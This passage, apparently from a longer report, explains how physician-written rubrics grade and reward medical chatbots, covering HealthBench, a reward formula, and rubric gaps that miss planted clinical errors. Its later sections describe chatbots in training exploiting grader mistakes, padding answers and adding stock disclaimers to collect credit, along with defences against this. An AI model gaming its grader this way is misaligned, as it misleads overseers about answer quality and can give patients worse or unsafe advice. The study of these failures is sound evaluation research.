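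The researchers took 336 remarks on which the experts had first disagreed and had two copies of GPT-4o debate them, each given one expert's label. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision only about half the time. Two automatic methods for improving the codebook without expert labels lowered accuracy on another test set from 55.0% to 51.2% with one and 48.7% with the other.

As with the retinal photographs, a mistake that all the models share causes no disagreement, so no expert sees it.

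### HealthBench: physicians' criteria for chatbot answers

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, uses expert criteria to test chatbots on medical questions. It contains 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations, describing what a good answer should contain and avoid. A language model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the answer earns or loses points accordingly. Once the criteria exist, testing another chatbot takes no more of the physicians' time.

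A smaller set of 34 "consensus" criteria covers matters that come up in many conversations, such as when to send someone to emergency care. Physicians also graded answers against these criteria themselves. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) count 60,896 such judgements by 186 physicians. The judgements cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and two physicians judged most cases.

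The model grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met") of 0.709 against the physicians. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always chose "met" would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with one another, and they disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

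A later check on 52 of the conversations was slightly less favourable. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports an F1 of about 0.67 for model graders and 0.73 between physicians.

We can learn little from these checks about the criteria written for single conversations, which make up most of the grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI search summaries, and 85% of the 41,180 criteria it applied were of this kind.

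### How a rubric becomes a reward

Developers can also train a chatbot on rubric grades. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, calculate the reward for an answer as:

r = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight. The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall.

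Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, and the chatbot answers: "Together they can cause bleeding, but one tablet won't hurt. Ask your pharmacist, or take paracetamol instead." An invented rubric might score it like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns about bleeding | 1.0 | yes | 1.0 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 0.7 | yes | 0.7 |
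| Suggests another painkiller | 0.3 | yes | 0.3 |
| Avoids calling a small dose safe | 0.9 | no | 0 |

The reward is 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. In training, the chatbot writes 16 answers to each question, and those with above-average rewards become more likely. If the average is 0.5, training reinforces this answer, including the advice that one tablet won't hurt.

Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and had it award a single mark out of ten, which worked better overall. They trained models this way on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others:

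| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model from reference answers | 35.9% |

Models trained on physicians' rubrics did no better than models trained on rubrics that a model wrote from good reference answers. Experts might therefore save time by writing or approving answers and leaving the criteria to a model. But the models were tested on HealthBench, which itself grades by rubric and so favours models trained on rubrics.

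### Rubrics against preference-based rewards

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares rubrics with reward models trained on preferences. For each scoring method, the researchers started with the same chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the same user requests. They had the chatbot write pairs of answers, scored the answers, and trained it with DPO on the 40% of pairs whose scores differed most.

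For the checklist method, a language model wrote a list of yes/no requirements for each request, and a larger Qwen model scored the answers on each requirement. The table gives results on two tests of following instructions, IFEval, which checks things like format and length, and InFoBench, which has more open-ended requests:

| How answers were scored | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 |
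| Skywork reward model | 76.0 | 82.0 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| The same judge with a checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 |

The last two rows best show the effect of the checklist, because they use the same judge. The results against the reward models are mixed. The checklist's lead over ArmoRM on InFoBench is small, and the Skywork reward model beat the checklist by a large margin on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests. The checklist method also needed much more computing, since the judge scored every requirement 25 times.

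No experts wrote checklists for this comparison, so it can't show whether an hour of expert time is better spent writing criteria or giving preference labels. Answering that would require both kinds of judgement from the same experts on the same tasks, and *JudgmentBench* (2026) notes that a lack of such data has limited direct comparisons.

### Errors that no criterion covers

A physician reading an answer can notice a mistake she didn't expect, but a grader with a fixed rubric mostly checks what is on the list. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail* by planting a single clinical error in each of many chatbot answers, including answers to 500 HealthBench questions. They used 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined 117 of the altered answers and judged in 80% of their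 reviews that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

The original and altered answers most often got the same score. Under HealthBench's rubrics, the original won 59.9% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win, where guessing would give 50%. Two other graders also produced mostly ties, so the main problem was probably gaps in the rubrics' coverage.

The rubrics were better at catching errors that physicians could foresee, such as telling a patient who needs urgent care to wait. The rubrics often missed wrong doses because nobody can list every number that an answer might get wrong.

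Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added a criterion for each kind of error. This caught 91% of invented studies, but the grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. Second, they had a model search for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. This caught about 78% of the planted errors but also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Some of those claims may have been wrong, since nobody had verified those answers.

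### Graders' mistakes and empty compliance

During training, a chatbot can learn to exploit its grader's mistakes. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the grader. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the chatbot had just begun to get credit for. A panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these credits at first and 65% by the end. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

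In about a third of the wrong credits, the grader had accepted one part of a criterion that required several. If a criterion requires a warning about bleeding and a list of symptoms, for example, the grader may accept the warning alone. Splitting such criteria in two would probably help.

A better grader doesn't solve the problem if the rubric rewards the wrong things. The panel preferred the chatbot trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original on 86% of prompts when judging answers by the rubric, but preferred the original on 78% when judging overall quality without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained chatbot's answers gained about one point for completeness but lost nearly three for conciseness and almost one for accuracy.

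About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. A chatbot can therefore raise its score by writing more. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a criterion that rewards advice to see a healthcare provider, which a stock disclaimer satisfies. HealthBench's physician-written criteria are more balanced, with 76% of the weight on what an answer should contain and 22.5% on avoiding faults.

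### Checking and revising the criteria

Several defences work during training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), answers lose reward once they exceed 4,096 tokens, which discourages padding. *Rubric Dropout*, as described in *RubricArmor* (2026), randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so that the list the chatbot trains on keeps changing. *RubricArmor* itself instead repairs faulty rubrics before training starts.

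*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also has the training grader and a stronger model from another family grade the chatbot's answers to unfamiliar questions every 20 steps. If the training grader's scores rise much faster, the chatbot is probably exploiting that grader. But both graders use the same rubric, so this check can't reveal a missing criterion.

Experts can look for missing criteria by reading a random sample of the chatbot's current answers. They should note any faults before they see the rubric, so that it doesn't limit what they look for. If 5% of answers contain a serious error that the rubric misses, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading the sample takes five hours at five minutes per answer. None of these studies tested such a check during training.

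Experts need to check more than once, because a chatbot can develop new faults after they have written the rubric. Ten rounds of 60 answers would take 50 hours, plus the time to revise the criteria. Experts might find faults faster by reading only the highest-scoring answers, much as OpenAI's labellers read the most convincing wrong solutions. But they need a random sample to estimate how common each fault is.
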